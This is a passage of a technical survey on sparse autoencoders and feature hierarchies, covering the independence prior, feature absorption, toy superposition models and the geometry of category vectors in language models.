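# Hierarchical concepts and the assumption of independent features in sparse dictionaries

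## Independent features, implied features and exclusive features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network to split that activity into parts that a person can name. Much of the theory behind the method assumes that these parts activate independently, and much of the artificial data on which people first tested it was generated the same way. Ordinary concepts are not independent, since every dog is an animal and a phrase about a dog is rarely also about a cat. Because of this mismatch, a unit that seems to detect animals may not activate on dogs.

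### Features, directions and dictionaries

When a language model reads a token (a word or a piece of one), each of its layers produces a list of $d$ numbers, the activation $a$. A feature is a concept that the model itself represents in that list, and the usual assumption gives each feature a direction. If $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ the strength with which the feature is present, then

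$$a = \sum_i x_i W_i .$$

The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) build on this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but caution that the features may be complicated functions of the text and that only the last step, from features to activation, is linear.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference. For example, if the directions for "dog" and "Tuesday" overlap slightly, a mention of a dog also changes the readout for "Tuesday". Interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

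A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the superposition. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write its two steps as

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $f_j$ is a latent. Row $j$ of $W_{enc}$ is the latent's encoder direction, which, with the bias, determines when the latent fires. Column $j$ of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat a$ when it fires. The two directions can differ. The decoder directions together form a dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than $\hat a$ has dimensions. People also use "dictionary" for the whole autoencoder.

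In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity term, here the L1 norm, or sum of latent activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the sparsity term, the autoencoder could reconstruct each activation from hundreds of latents that need not mean anything. The autoencoder can lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every latent and lengthening its decoder direction, so implementers often fix the length of the decoder directions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Other designs penalise L0, the number of active latents, regardless of their size. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty and instead keep the $K$ largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero.

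A latent is a unit of the autoencoder, and a feature is something in the model under study. It is unclear whether latents match features.

### Where independence comes in

Let $s_i$ be 1 when feature $i$ is active and 0 when it is not, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which it is active. The features are independent if the probability of any pattern of activity is the product of the separate probabilities:

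$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_i p_i^{\,s_i}(1-p_i)^{1-s_i}.$$

Toy models have independence built into their data. Elhage and colleagues gave their small networks artificial inputs in which each feature $x_i$ was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They started with features that were independent, equally important and equally sparse, because this case is by far the easiest to reason about, and later studied less uniform cases.

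Their mathematical analysis also relies on independence. They split the network's loss by the number of active features, using the binomial expansion of $((1-S)+S)^n$. When $S$ is close to 1, inputs with at most one active feature dominate, so the analysis can focus on inputs with exactly one. But if "dog" never occurs without "animal", every input with a dog in it has at least two active features, no matter how sparse the data is.

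The assumption enters a second time through the sparsity term, and this was known long before anyone trained a dictionary on a language model. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, analysed a code for images that minimised squared error plus $\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$, where the $a_i$ are coefficients (the counterpart of latents) and $S$ is now a cost function such as the absolute value. Treat the cost as a negative log-probability, and the sum turns into a product:

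$$P(a)\;\propto\; e^{-\beta\sum_i S(a_i)}=\prod_i e^{-\beta S(a_i)} .$$

Summing a separate penalty for each coefficient therefore assumes a prior in which the coefficients are independent. Olshausen already suspected that this prior was inadequate for natural images, and suggested one with pairwise or higher-order dependencies.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reading to present-day autoencoders. An L1 penalty amounts to assuming that the latents are independent draws from one Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Under an L0 penalty, all sets of active latents of a given size are equally likely, and under TopK all sets of size $K$ are. TopK latents are not strictly independent, because exactly $K$ of the $M$ latents fire, so when one fires the others are less likely to. The resulting correlation between each pair is $-1/(M-1)$, which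 is negligible in a dictionary of thousands. More importantly, no pair is more likely to fire together than any other, so "animal" with "dog" is no more likely than "animal" with "carburettor".

A prior that treats features as independent doesn't prevent an SAE with an L1 penalty from learning two latents that always fire together, if they improve reconstruction enough. But the product form of the prior doesn't reduce the penalty for predictable firings. An "animal" latent adds the same penalty on an input where "dog" has already fired, which implies an animal, as on an input where no other latent suggests one. A dictionary can therefore reduce its total penalty if it can drop the predictable firing and still reconstruct the activation.

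There is some disagreement about where the independence assumption comes from. Lubana and colleagues trace it to the idea of features as directions. They argue that if each direction can be manipulated independently, the theory implicitly assumes that the data consist of independently varying parts. That seems too strong. The sum $\sum_i x_i W_i$ is well defined for any joint distribution of the $x_i$, and being able to change one coefficient by hand does not imply that the coefficients vary independently in text. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, attribute the assumption to the training objective. Their formal statement of the linear hypothesis requires more directions than dimensions, nearly orthogonal directions, and few active coefficients, but it does not restrict which coefficients are active together.

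(Both papers are mainly about another independence, between positions. Lubana and colleagues show that standard SAEs treat successive tokens as unrelated, and Mencattini and colleagues prove the same for neighbouring patches of an image. A dictionary could get the relation between one token and the next entirely right and still have no way to favour "dog" with "animal" at a single token.)

Measurements of superposition can also rely on this assumption. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses an SAE to estimate how many features a network effectively holds. Its stated conditions include that features contribute independent information and that the structure is relatively flat rather than hierarchical.

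### Implication

Chanin and colleagues call two features a hierarchy, with $f_1$ as parent and $f_2$ as child, if $f_2 \Rightarrow f_1$, meaning that the parent is active whenever the child is. In one of their simulations, one feature (here called "animal") is active on 25% of inputs and another ("dog") on 5%. The two features are independent at first, and then "dog" is active only when "animal" is. Each feature's overall rate is the same in both columns below, and only the joint probabilities differ.

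| | Independent | "Dog" implies "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| animal and dog | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| animal, no dog | 0.2375 | 0.20 |
| dog, no animal | 0.0375 | 0 |
| neither | 0.7125 | 0.75 |

Under independence the joint rate is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, so three quarters of all dogs would turn up without an animal. Under implication the joint rate is the full 0.05. The correlation between the two features is

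$$\frac{0.05-0.0125}{\sqrt{0.25\cdot 0.75}\,\sqrt{0.05\cdot 0.95}}\approx 0.40 .$$

That is the highest correlation these two rates allow, because the features cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. A rule without exceptions can therefore produce a correlation that looks modest. Correlation is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which feature implies the other. "Animal" is certain given "dog", but "dog" has only a 20% chance given "animal". Identifying parents and children therefore requires conditional probabilities in both directions.

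Suppose the only animals in the data were dogs. The features "animal" and "dog" would then always occur together, and *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such features. Let $v$ be the direction of "animal" and $r_{dog}$ the part specific to dogs. If both always had the same strength, the activations would only ever contain the sum $u_{dog}=v+r_{dog}$. Data on other animals makes it possible to identify $v$, because their activations contain $v$ without $r_{dog}$.

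### Exclusion

Now give "animal" five children: dog, cat, horse, bird and fish, each active on 5% of inputs and never two at once. Children of one parent are siblings, and siblings are exclusive if at most one of them is active at a time. The five rates add up to 25%, so every animal in this example is exactly one of the five. For dog and cat the joint probabilities are these:

| | All inputs, independent | All inputs, exclusive | Animal inputs, independent | Animal inputs, exclusive |
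|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| dog only | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| cat only | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| neither | 0.9025 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Over all inputs, two exclusive features with the same rate $q$ have a correlation of $-q/(1-q)$, here about −0.05. A researcher scanning a table of pairwise correlations would overlook a value this small, although the two features never occur together, which is as strict a constraint as the implication above. Among animal inputs, each sibling has a rate of 0.2, so the correlation is −0.25.

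The overall correlation is small for two reasons. First, rare features seldom occur together even when they are independent, so exclusion changes little. Two independent features that each occur once in ten thousand inputs would coincide about once in a hundred million, so never seeing them together would not show that they exclude each other. Second, sharing a parent raises the correlation. If dog and cat occurred only among animals but were independent there, both would appear together on 1% of all inputs, four times the rate under full independence, and their overall correlation would be about +0.16. Exclusion lowers it to −0.05. A correlation near zero between siblings can therefore result from two strong dependencies that nearly cancel.

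### Sparse and dependent at once

Features can be sparse without being independent, but the two properties are easy to confuse because toy data usually have both. In the running example, six features could form 64 patterns, but the hierarchy permits only six. Either no feature is active, which happens on 75% of inputs, or "animal" is active with one of its five kinds. The average number of active features is 0.5, and it would also be 0.5 if the same six features were independent, so the two cases have the same L0. However, about 35% of inputs would have exactly one active feature if the features were independent, while no input does in the hierarchy.

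Making features rarer does not remove the dependence either. Dividing every rate by a thousand, so that "animal" is active on one input in 4,000, raises the correlation between "dog" and "animal" from 0.40 to about 0.45. The siblings' correlation remains −0.25 among animal inputs but shrinks to about −0.00005 over all inputs. Sparsity may therefore justify ignoring some interference, but it does not justify treating a parent and its child as independent.

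### Concepts that do not form a tree

In a tree every feature has at most one parent. If siblings are independent of one another once the parent is given, the joint probability is

$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_i P\big(s_i \mid s_{parent(i)}\big),$$

with a probability of zero for an active child under an inactive parent. (A feature at the top has no parent and keeps its plain probability.) Exclusive siblings need a further rule, that at most one of them is active, because the formula still lets dog and cat appear together.

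First letters are among the tidiest cases in language. The token "short" always starts with S, and no token starts with both S and T. Classes of tokens can be similarly tidy, since "7" is a digit and every digit is a numeral. Most concepts are messier. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) uses a directed acyclic graph instead of a tree, so a concept may have several parents. Arrows run from general to specific concepts and never form a loop. The graph leaves out shortcuts, so "animal" has no direct arrow to "poodle" when "dog" lies between them. Arrows can lead to specific aspects of a concept as well as kinds of it, as with "tennis" and "tennis racket".

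Even among letters, features often have several parents. A capital L falls under both "starts with L" and "upper case", and "upper case" also applies to every other letter of the alphabet. Colour and shape overlap in the same way. A tree that divides objects by colour first needs a separate "triangle" under every colour, and a tree that starts with shape has to repeat the colours under every shape. Some such pairs may be nearly independent, since knowing that an object is brown does little to help us predict whether it is a table, but red and blue exclude each other on a plain surface. One set of features can therefore contain independent, implied and exclusive pairs.

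Many implications hold only most of the time. Grandien and colleagues say that a child "typically" implies its parent, and measure this as the share of the child's firings in which the parent is also active. They point out that one can be confident of seeing a racket without knowing whether it is for tennis or squash. In the running example, if a tenth of "dog" firings came from things like hot dogs, with no animal present, the joint rate would be 0.045 and the correlation would fall from 0.40 to about 0.34. A strict definition would then no longer count "animal" as the parent, even though the dependence is only slightly weaker.

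### What dictionaries do with dependent features

Researchers have names for several ways in which the latents of a dictionary depart from one latent per feature.

In feature absorption, a parent's latent does not fire on some inputs where the parent is present, because a child's latent includes the parent direction. For example, the "dog" latent fires alone and adds $v+r_{dog}$. In feature splitting, one general latent in a small dictionary becomes several specific latents in a larger one, such as when a latent for "starts with L" is replaced by one for capital L and another for lowercase l. In feature composition, one latent represents a combination of separate features, such as "red triangle". In feature hedging, a latent in a dictionary with too few latents mixes in parts of correlated features, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

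Splitting can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues think the two latents for L are easy to identify and, for some purposes, more useful than one. They consider absorption worse, because the parent's latent still looks like a detector for the whole concept.

Composition makes it harder to say what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues treat "cat" and "car" as features and "cat+car" as a mixture, which few would dispute. "Red triangle" is less clear, since a network might have good reason to represent that combination as a feature of its own.

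*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports mixing similar to hedging in simulations where the dictionary is allowed too few latents per input, rather than too few in total. In these simulations, a feature's latent also includes positive components of features positively correlated with it and negative components of those negatively correlated with it.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a generator of artificial test data for SAEs, is based on the view that real features are "rarely independent". It has separate controls for correlation, which it links to hedging, and for hierarchy, which it links to absorption. Separate controls are convenient for experiments, but in natural data correlation and hierarchy occur together. For example, "dog" is a child of "animal" and the two also have a correlation of 0.40, so either the hierarchy or the correlation could cause a flaw in an "animal" latent.

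## Small networks trained on correlated and exclusive features

Dependence between features changes what a network learns, even one with only two hidden dimensions. Experiments on networks this small have an advantage over work on language models because the experimenter chooses the features and knows exactly which ones occur together.

### The experiments of 2022

Elhage and colleagues used what they called the ReLU output model. It compresses $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover them:

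$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b).$$

The network uses each direction $W_i$, a column of $W$, both to store feature $i$ and to read it out. For a single feature the readout is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is interference from the other features. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

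Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps the network. It instead learns the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. The ReLU makes superposition useful because it sets negative readouts to zero. If "dog" and "cat" point in opposite directions, an active "dog" feature pushes the readout for "cat" below zero, and the ReLU removes the error.

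When the features were independent, equally important and active equally often, the learned directions formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues then generated data with two kinds of dependence between features. In a correlated set, one random draw made the features either all active or all zero, though their strengths varied separately. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature, picked at random, was active at a time.

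| Features | Dimensions | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Two correlated pairs | 2 | Partners at right angles |
| Two anticorrelated pairs | 2 | Partners in opposite directions |
| Three correlated pairs | 2 | A hexagon, with partners side by side |
| Two correlated sets of ten | 10 | Nearly right angles within each set |

The network placed correlated features at right angles when there was room, and next to each other otherwise. When the features were also dense, it could collapse a pair, storing only the sum, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and dropping the difference, $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair collapsed when features were active on less than about 5% of inputs. One pair collapsed between 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three above roughly 25%. Above about 50%, the solution looked much like ordinary principal components.

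Neither kind of data contains a hierarchy. Features in a correlated set imply each other, as "animal" and "dog" would if dogs were the only animals. Features in an anticorrelated set exclude each other, like sibling concepts without a parent. A hierarchy falls between these cases because "dog" implies "animal" but "animal" does not imply "dog".

### Two features in one dimension

The one-way case can be worked out by hand with two features and a single dimension, where each feature is either 0 or 1. The loss is the expected squared error, summed over both features with equal importance.

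Opposite directions mean $W=[1,-1]$ with both biases at zero. The hidden value is $h=x_1-x_2$, and the readouts are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is active, both readouts are correct. If both are active, $h=0$, the network reads out nothing, and the squared error is $1+1=2$. The loss is therefore twice the probability that both features are active:

- For dog and cat, which never occur together, it is 0.
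- For two independent features at a rate of 0.05, it is $2\times0.05^2=0.005$.
- For animal and dog, which occur together on 5% of inputs, it is $2\times0.05=0.10$.

The network can also store both features in the same direction, $W=[1,1]$, with a bias of 0 for the first and −1 for the second. The hidden value $h$ is then the number of active features. For animal and dog, an animal that is not a dog gives $h=1$, so the readouts are 1 for "animal" and 0 for "dog", both correct. A dog gives $h=2$, so the readout for "dog" is correct at $2-1=1$, but the readout for "animal" is 2 when it should be 1. This error of 1 occurs on 5% of inputs, so the loss is 0.05.

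The same layout is bad for the other pairs because the network misidentifies the second feature as the first whenever the second occurs alone. The table also includes a third option, dropping the second feature.

| | Dog and cat, exclusive | Independent, 5% each | Animal and dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Same direction | 0.10 | 0.0975 | 0.05 |
| Second feature dropped | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

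For the parent and child, sharing a direction and dropping the child both give a loss of 0.05, but only because the biases are round numbers. A bias of −0.2 for "animal" spreads its error over dogs and other animals and lowers the shared-direction loss to 0.04. The best bias for a dropped child is its average value, 0.05, which gives a loss of 0.0475. Opposite directions still have a loss of about 0.094 with their best biases. Letting the lengths of the directions vary reduces the loss further, to below 0.03 when "animal" has length 0.92 and "dog" has length 0.82 in the same direction.

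Another option is to keep the directions opposite but make the child's longer, with $W=[1,-1.618]$ and zero biases, which halves the loss. On a dog, $h=-0.618$, so the readout for "dog" is exactly 1 and the readout for "animal" is 0. The remaining loss of 0.05 comes entirely from the parent readout being 0 whenever the child is active. This resembles feature absorption, although the network has no sparsity penalty and the cause is a shortage of dimensions.

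Elhage and colleagues compared three layouts for two features in one dimension, $[1,0]$, $[0,1]$ and $[1,-1]$. They left out $[1,1]$, which is reasonable for independent features, but $[1,1]$ is the layout that suits a parent and child. It works only if each feature is either fully on or fully off. If strengths vary, as they did in the 2022 data, $h=1$ could come from a strong animal feature alone or from weak animal and dog features together, and no bias can separate the two cases.

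### Interference that helps

The 2022 experiments encouraged the view that interference is noise, which a network keeps small through its geometry and then filters out with the ReLU. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still uses the same toy model, giving each feature its own firing probability. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues argue that the noise account is incomplete once the data have realistic correlations.

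Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. Each input represents 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each of these words that appears in them and a 0 for each that doesn't. There are about 1.6 million training inputs. The network is again the ReLU output model, so the true features are known, as in 2022, but the correlations between them come from real text.

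In this data, interference can carry information. If a passage contains "December", it is more likely to contain "Christmas", so some overlap between the two directions moves the readout for "Christmas" the right way. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. The mathematics is simplest without the ReLU. The best linear network projects the input onto its top $m$ principal components, so $W^TW$ is a projection matrix $P$. If the data vary along no more than $m$ directions, the reconstruction is perfect, and after centring the features the interference on feature $i$ is

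$$\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j=(1-P_{ii})\,x_i .$$

The feature's own signal supplies the share $P_{ii}$, and the other features supply exactly what is missing.

Real text varies along more directions than that, so part of the interference is still noise. The running example shows how large that part can be. A linear network with one dimension would store "animal" and "dog" in the same direction, with lengths of about 0.97 and 0.24. Its loss would be 0.038, which is lower than the loss from dropping "dog", even with the best bias. But the readout for "dog" would be 0.22 on an animal that is not a dog and only 0.28 on a dog. The readout is mostly a guess based on "animal", close to the 20% chance that an animal is a dog, so the network would detect dogs poorly despite its low squared error.

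Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, partly determines whether a network with a ReLU uses this kind of solution. Filtering out interference requires directions of about unit length, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features represented. For a projection onto $m$ dimensions, they add up to $m$. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the first sum can be up to ten times the second. Weight decay therefore favours solutions that use the correlations, especially when there are few dimensions.

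In Prieto and colleagues' experiments with 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The science cluster contained smaller clusters for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. With 800 dimensions the clustering was weaker, but it returned when they added weight decay. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. A plain principal component analysis of the month data gave the same circle, and a linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

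"Beatles" illustrates both mechanisms. When it was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members reached $R^2$ values above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most false alarms in similar passages without the word. The network also relies on context to reconstruct "Christmas". Its readout was only about 0.2 when the word stood alone, so the network recovers it less well in unusual contexts.

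In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features represented side by side, and pairs merged into a principal component. They treated both as fallbacks for a network without enough room. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the data. In the earlier correlated pairs, every principal component carried substantial variance, so there was no small set of shared directions to exploit, and a projection could only merge the members of each pair. In text, many words share a few strong components. The older mechanism still appeared on artificial data with twelve features correlated in a circle. The ReLU network reproduced the circle with fewer than six dimensions, switched to opposite pairs between six and ten, and gave each feature its own direction with twelve.

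A meaningful cluster also doesn't prove that the network represents its members well. Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 still clustered with related words. The network had learned their approximate positions before it could reconstruct them individually.

### How siblings share a direction and still repel

These results seem to conflict over sibling concepts. In the 2022 experiments, the networks put exclusive features in opposite directions, while in the text experiments they put related words close together. Part of the explanation is the unit of data. January and February exclude each other at a single token, but a passage of 20 lines often contains both. The word features of Prieto and colleagues are therefore often positively correlated, even though the same concepts would be exclusive if measured token by token.

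Even for strictly exclusive siblings, however, there is no contradiction. Each child's direction is again $u_i=v+r_i$, a shared part plus a specific one. Suppose that the $K$ specific parts have the same length $\rho$, that every pair of them has the same cosine $c$, and that they sum to zero. Then

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_i r_i\Big\rVert^2=K\rho^2+K(K-1)\rho^2c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

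For two siblings the cosine is −1, which gives the opposite pair reported in 2022. For five siblings (dog, cat, horse, bird and fish) it is −0.25. The correlation between any two of the five among animal inputs is also −0.25, because exactly one of them is active on every animal input, so their activities, measured from their averages, also sum to zero.

If $v$ makes the same angle with every $r_i$, that angle must be a right angle, because the $r_i$ sum to zero. The cosine between the whole directions of two siblings is then

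$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2-\rho^2/(K-1)}{\lVert v\rVert^2+\rho^2}.$$

When the shared and specific parts have equal length, the overall cosine between any two of the five animals is 0.375. The angle between "dog" and "cat" is therefore acute when measured from the origin, but obtuse when measured from the centre of the animals. With five siblings, the overall cosine is positive whenever $v$ is more than half as long as $r_i$.

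The assumption that the specific parts sum to zero is weak here. Every animal in the example is one of the five kinds, so anything the five $r_i$ have in common can be moved into $v$ without changing any activation. The assumption of equal angles is stronger, because five directions with equal negative cosines form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, and need four dimensions. In two dimensions, the most even arrangement is a pentagon, where neighbours have a cosine of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81, so the average is still −0.25.

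Elhage and colleagues obtained the simplex in a related way, by starting with $n$ orthogonal directions and removing the single direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, in which all features are active together. They called the result, in a sense, the least superposition possible, since it removes only one dimension. This causes no loss for exclusive features, because the ReLU sets the negative overlaps to zero.

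Five mutually exclusive siblings that are either fully on or fully off also fit exactly into two dimensions as a pentagon, if each direction has a length of about 1.20 and each bias is −0.45. The negative bias removes the overlap between neighbours. Exclusion alone therefore does not imply a simplex, and a measured cosine of −0.25 would indicate that the network also has enough room to separate the siblings evenly.

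### Broad distinctions before fine ones

A shared part with evenly spaced specific parts also follows from an older theory about how networks learn categories. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studied a network with two layers of weights and no ReLU. The input represents an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to output the item's properties, such as being able to fly. The network is linear, so its output is $\hat y=W^2W^1x$, where the superscripts are layer numbers.

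The theory starts from the matrix of correlations between items and properties. A singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and its singular value $s$ measures how strongly the two go together. In an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates animals from plants, and weaker modes separate bird from fish and flower from tree.

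If the weights start out small, training strengthens each mode separately. With a time constant $\tau$ and a small starting strength $\epsilon$, the time needed to learn a mode is about

$$t\approx\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}.$$

The network learns strong modes first, and each mode rises abruptly after a long period of little change. With only one layer of weights, the factor $1/s$ disappears and all modes develop at about the same time. The order therefore depends on depth, even though extra layers don't let a linear network compute anything new.

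To connect this with hierarchies, Saxe and colleagues generated properties on a tree whose leaves are the items. Each property starts at the root as +1 or −1 and has a small chance of flipping along every branch, so items with a more recent common ancestor share more properties. They showed that one mode is the same for all items, and that every branching point with $B$ branches adds $B-1$ modes, which contrast its branches and sum to zero across them. Modes from branching points further down the tree have smaller singular values.

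Suppose the tree has two classes, animals and plants, with five kinds in each, and a flip probability of 0.1 per branch. Two kinds of animal then have a similarity of $0.8^2=0.64$, while an animal and a plant have a similarity of $0.8^4\approx0.41$. The singular value of the mode that separates animals from plants is about 2.05 times as large as those of the modes within each class, so the network takes roughly twice as long to learn to tell dogs from cats as to tell animals from plants. After it has learned to tell animals from plants but before it can tell dogs from cats, it represents all five animals identically.

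The four modes within the animals all have the same singular value, and their patterns over dog, cat, horse, bird and fish each sum to zero. In the trained network's hidden layer, the specific parts of the five animals therefore form the simplex, with a cosine of −0.25 between each pair. The shared part comes from the modes higher up the tree. In this example, the overall cosine is about 0.29 between dog and cat and 0.14 between dog and rose.

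Learning in abrupt, ordered stages also produces temporary errors. In the small example, the network at first predicts more and more strongly that a salmon can fly, because the early modes group the salmon with the canary. This prediction weakens only once the mode that separates birds from fish develops. If training stopped before then, the network could represent the general concept well but make wrong predictions about its members.

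Networks do not always learn broad categories before fine ones. Saxe and colleagues constructed similarity patterns in which intermediate or specific categories have the largest singular values, and the network learns those first. This happens when lower-level categories are strongly dissimilar from one another. Modes are also not the same as features. The animal–plant mode is an axis with animals at one end and plants at the other. The four modes among the animals have equal strength, so any rotation of them describes the data equally well, and no single mode has to correspond to "dog".

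The network of Saxe and colleagues also has a teacher that supplies the correct properties of every item. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, object that a theory of this kind does not cover embeddings learned from raw text. They start from how often words occur near each other, and prove that if this frequency depends only on the distance between two words in a tree of concepts, and decreases with distance, the main components of the word vectors again go from broad to fine. The first varies only with depth in the tree, the next separates the largest branches, and later ones separate smaller branches. They confirmed the pattern in vectors from word2vec, a simple word-embedding method, and found a similar one in a language model. So neither a teacher nor a deep network is necessary for broad-to-fine components. The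 separate claim about the order in which a network learns these components does rest on the dynamics Saxe and colleagues analysed.

### What toy networks cannot show about language models

Experiments on small networks can show that a given kind of data is enough to produce a given geometry under a given training objective, but not that the same cause produced a similar geometry elsewhere. Prieto and colleagues explain circles by co-occurrence in the data, but they also describe a network that learns addition modulo 113 and arranges its numbers in circles even though no pair of numbers in its data is correlated. This network computes the answer using sines and cosines, which form a circle when plotted against each other. Finding a circle of months in a language model therefore doesn't establish whether co-occurrence or computation produced it.

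The ReLU output model also differs from a language model in its objective. It only has to reproduce its input, and every feature contributes to the loss in proportion to a fixed importance. A language model has to predict the next token, and may need "animal" in one context and only "dog" in another. Prieto and colleagues came closer to this setting by training a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on WikiText-103. They again found clusters by meaning and months arranged in a circle. But the transformer's task was to list the words that had already appeared in the text, which is closer to the bag-of-words task than to next-token prediction.

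The toy autoencoders also store and read each feature along the same direction. In a language model, one layer can write a feature along one direction and a later layer can read it along another. Prieto and colleagues leave networks with separate directions to future work. In the one-dimensional example, using separate directions would change the losses, so the table above is not a reliable guide to cosines in a real model. It would still not allow both parent and child to be reconstructed perfectly, however often they are active.

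Training does not always find the best geometry, even in the toy setting. Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model with two hidden dimensions several times and keep the fit with the lowest loss. One of the collapsed pairs came from a failure of optimisation. They suspected that the neat shapes were at least partly peculiar to their model, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

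The largest gap for the study of hierarchies is that none of these experiments trained a ReLU network on data where exclusive child features always imply their parent. Only the arithmetic above supports the preference for a shared direction in that case. The correlated sets of 2022 have no one-way implication, and the word features of 2026 have few strict implications, since a passage can contain the word "dog" without the word "animal". The items of Saxe and colleagues do form a tree, but their network is linear and does not need superposition.

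## How language models arrange categories and their members

A language model's features, unlike those of a toy network, aren't known in advance, so researchers have to start from concepts that people already use, such as "animal", and look for vectors that behave like them. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) did this for more than 900 concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They also derived, from a few assumptions, how the vector of a parent concept should relate to those of its children.

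### From a direction to a vector

Their account covers only the last step of the model. The model computes a final activation $\lambda(x)$ from a text $x$. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$, its unembedding, and the probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$.

Only these dot products affect the predictions. One can stretch the token vectors and shrink the activations to match without changing a single probability, so the angle between two raw token vectors means little by itself. Park and colleagues therefore choose a particular way to measure angles, which they call the causal inner product. Under it, concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, are at right angles. They estimate it by whitening the token vectors:

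$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y)-\mathrm{E}[\gamma]\big).$$

Whitening centers the token vectors at the origin and rescales the space so that they vary equally in every direction. The matching transformation turns the activation into $\ell(x)$.

Park and colleagues' earlier work handled concepts with natural opposites, such as male and female, and gave each a direction without a length. "Animal" has no natural opposite. They now say that a vector $v$ represents "animal" if adding it to $\ell(x)$ makes animal words more likely without changing concepts that vary independently of "animal" or concepts that distinguish one animal from another.

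Adding $v$ multiplies the odds of token $y_1$ against token $y_0$ by $\exp\big(v\cdot(g(y_1)-g(y_0))\big)$. The odds of "dog" against "cat" must stay the same, so both words have the same dot product with $v$. The same reasoning applies to any two non-animal words, and a suitable choice of origin makes their dot products with $v$ zero. The natural length for $v$ is then the one for which $v\cdot g(y)=\lVert v\rVert^2$ for every animal word. Park and colleagues expect training to produce this only approximately, with the dot products of real words scattered around the two values.

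### Why implication leads to a right angle

Let $u$ be the vector for "dog", which covers words such as "poodle". The dot products are then:

| Word $y$ | $v\cdot g(y)$ | $u\cdot g(y)$ | $(u-v)\cdot g(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | $\lVert v\rVert^2$ | $\lVert u\rVert^2$ | $\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2$ |
| Another animal | $\lVert v\rVert^2$ | 0 | $-\lVert v\rVert^2$ |
| Not an animal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

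Implication enters through a missing row, since no word is a dog but not an animal. Adding $u-v$ therefore raises dog words relative to other animal words and leaves the odds among all remaining words unchanged. In other words, $u-v$ represents the contrast between dogs and other animals. That contrast distinguishes one animal from another, so adding $v$ must not affect it. Under the causal inner product, this means that

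$$v\cdot(u-v)=0 .$$

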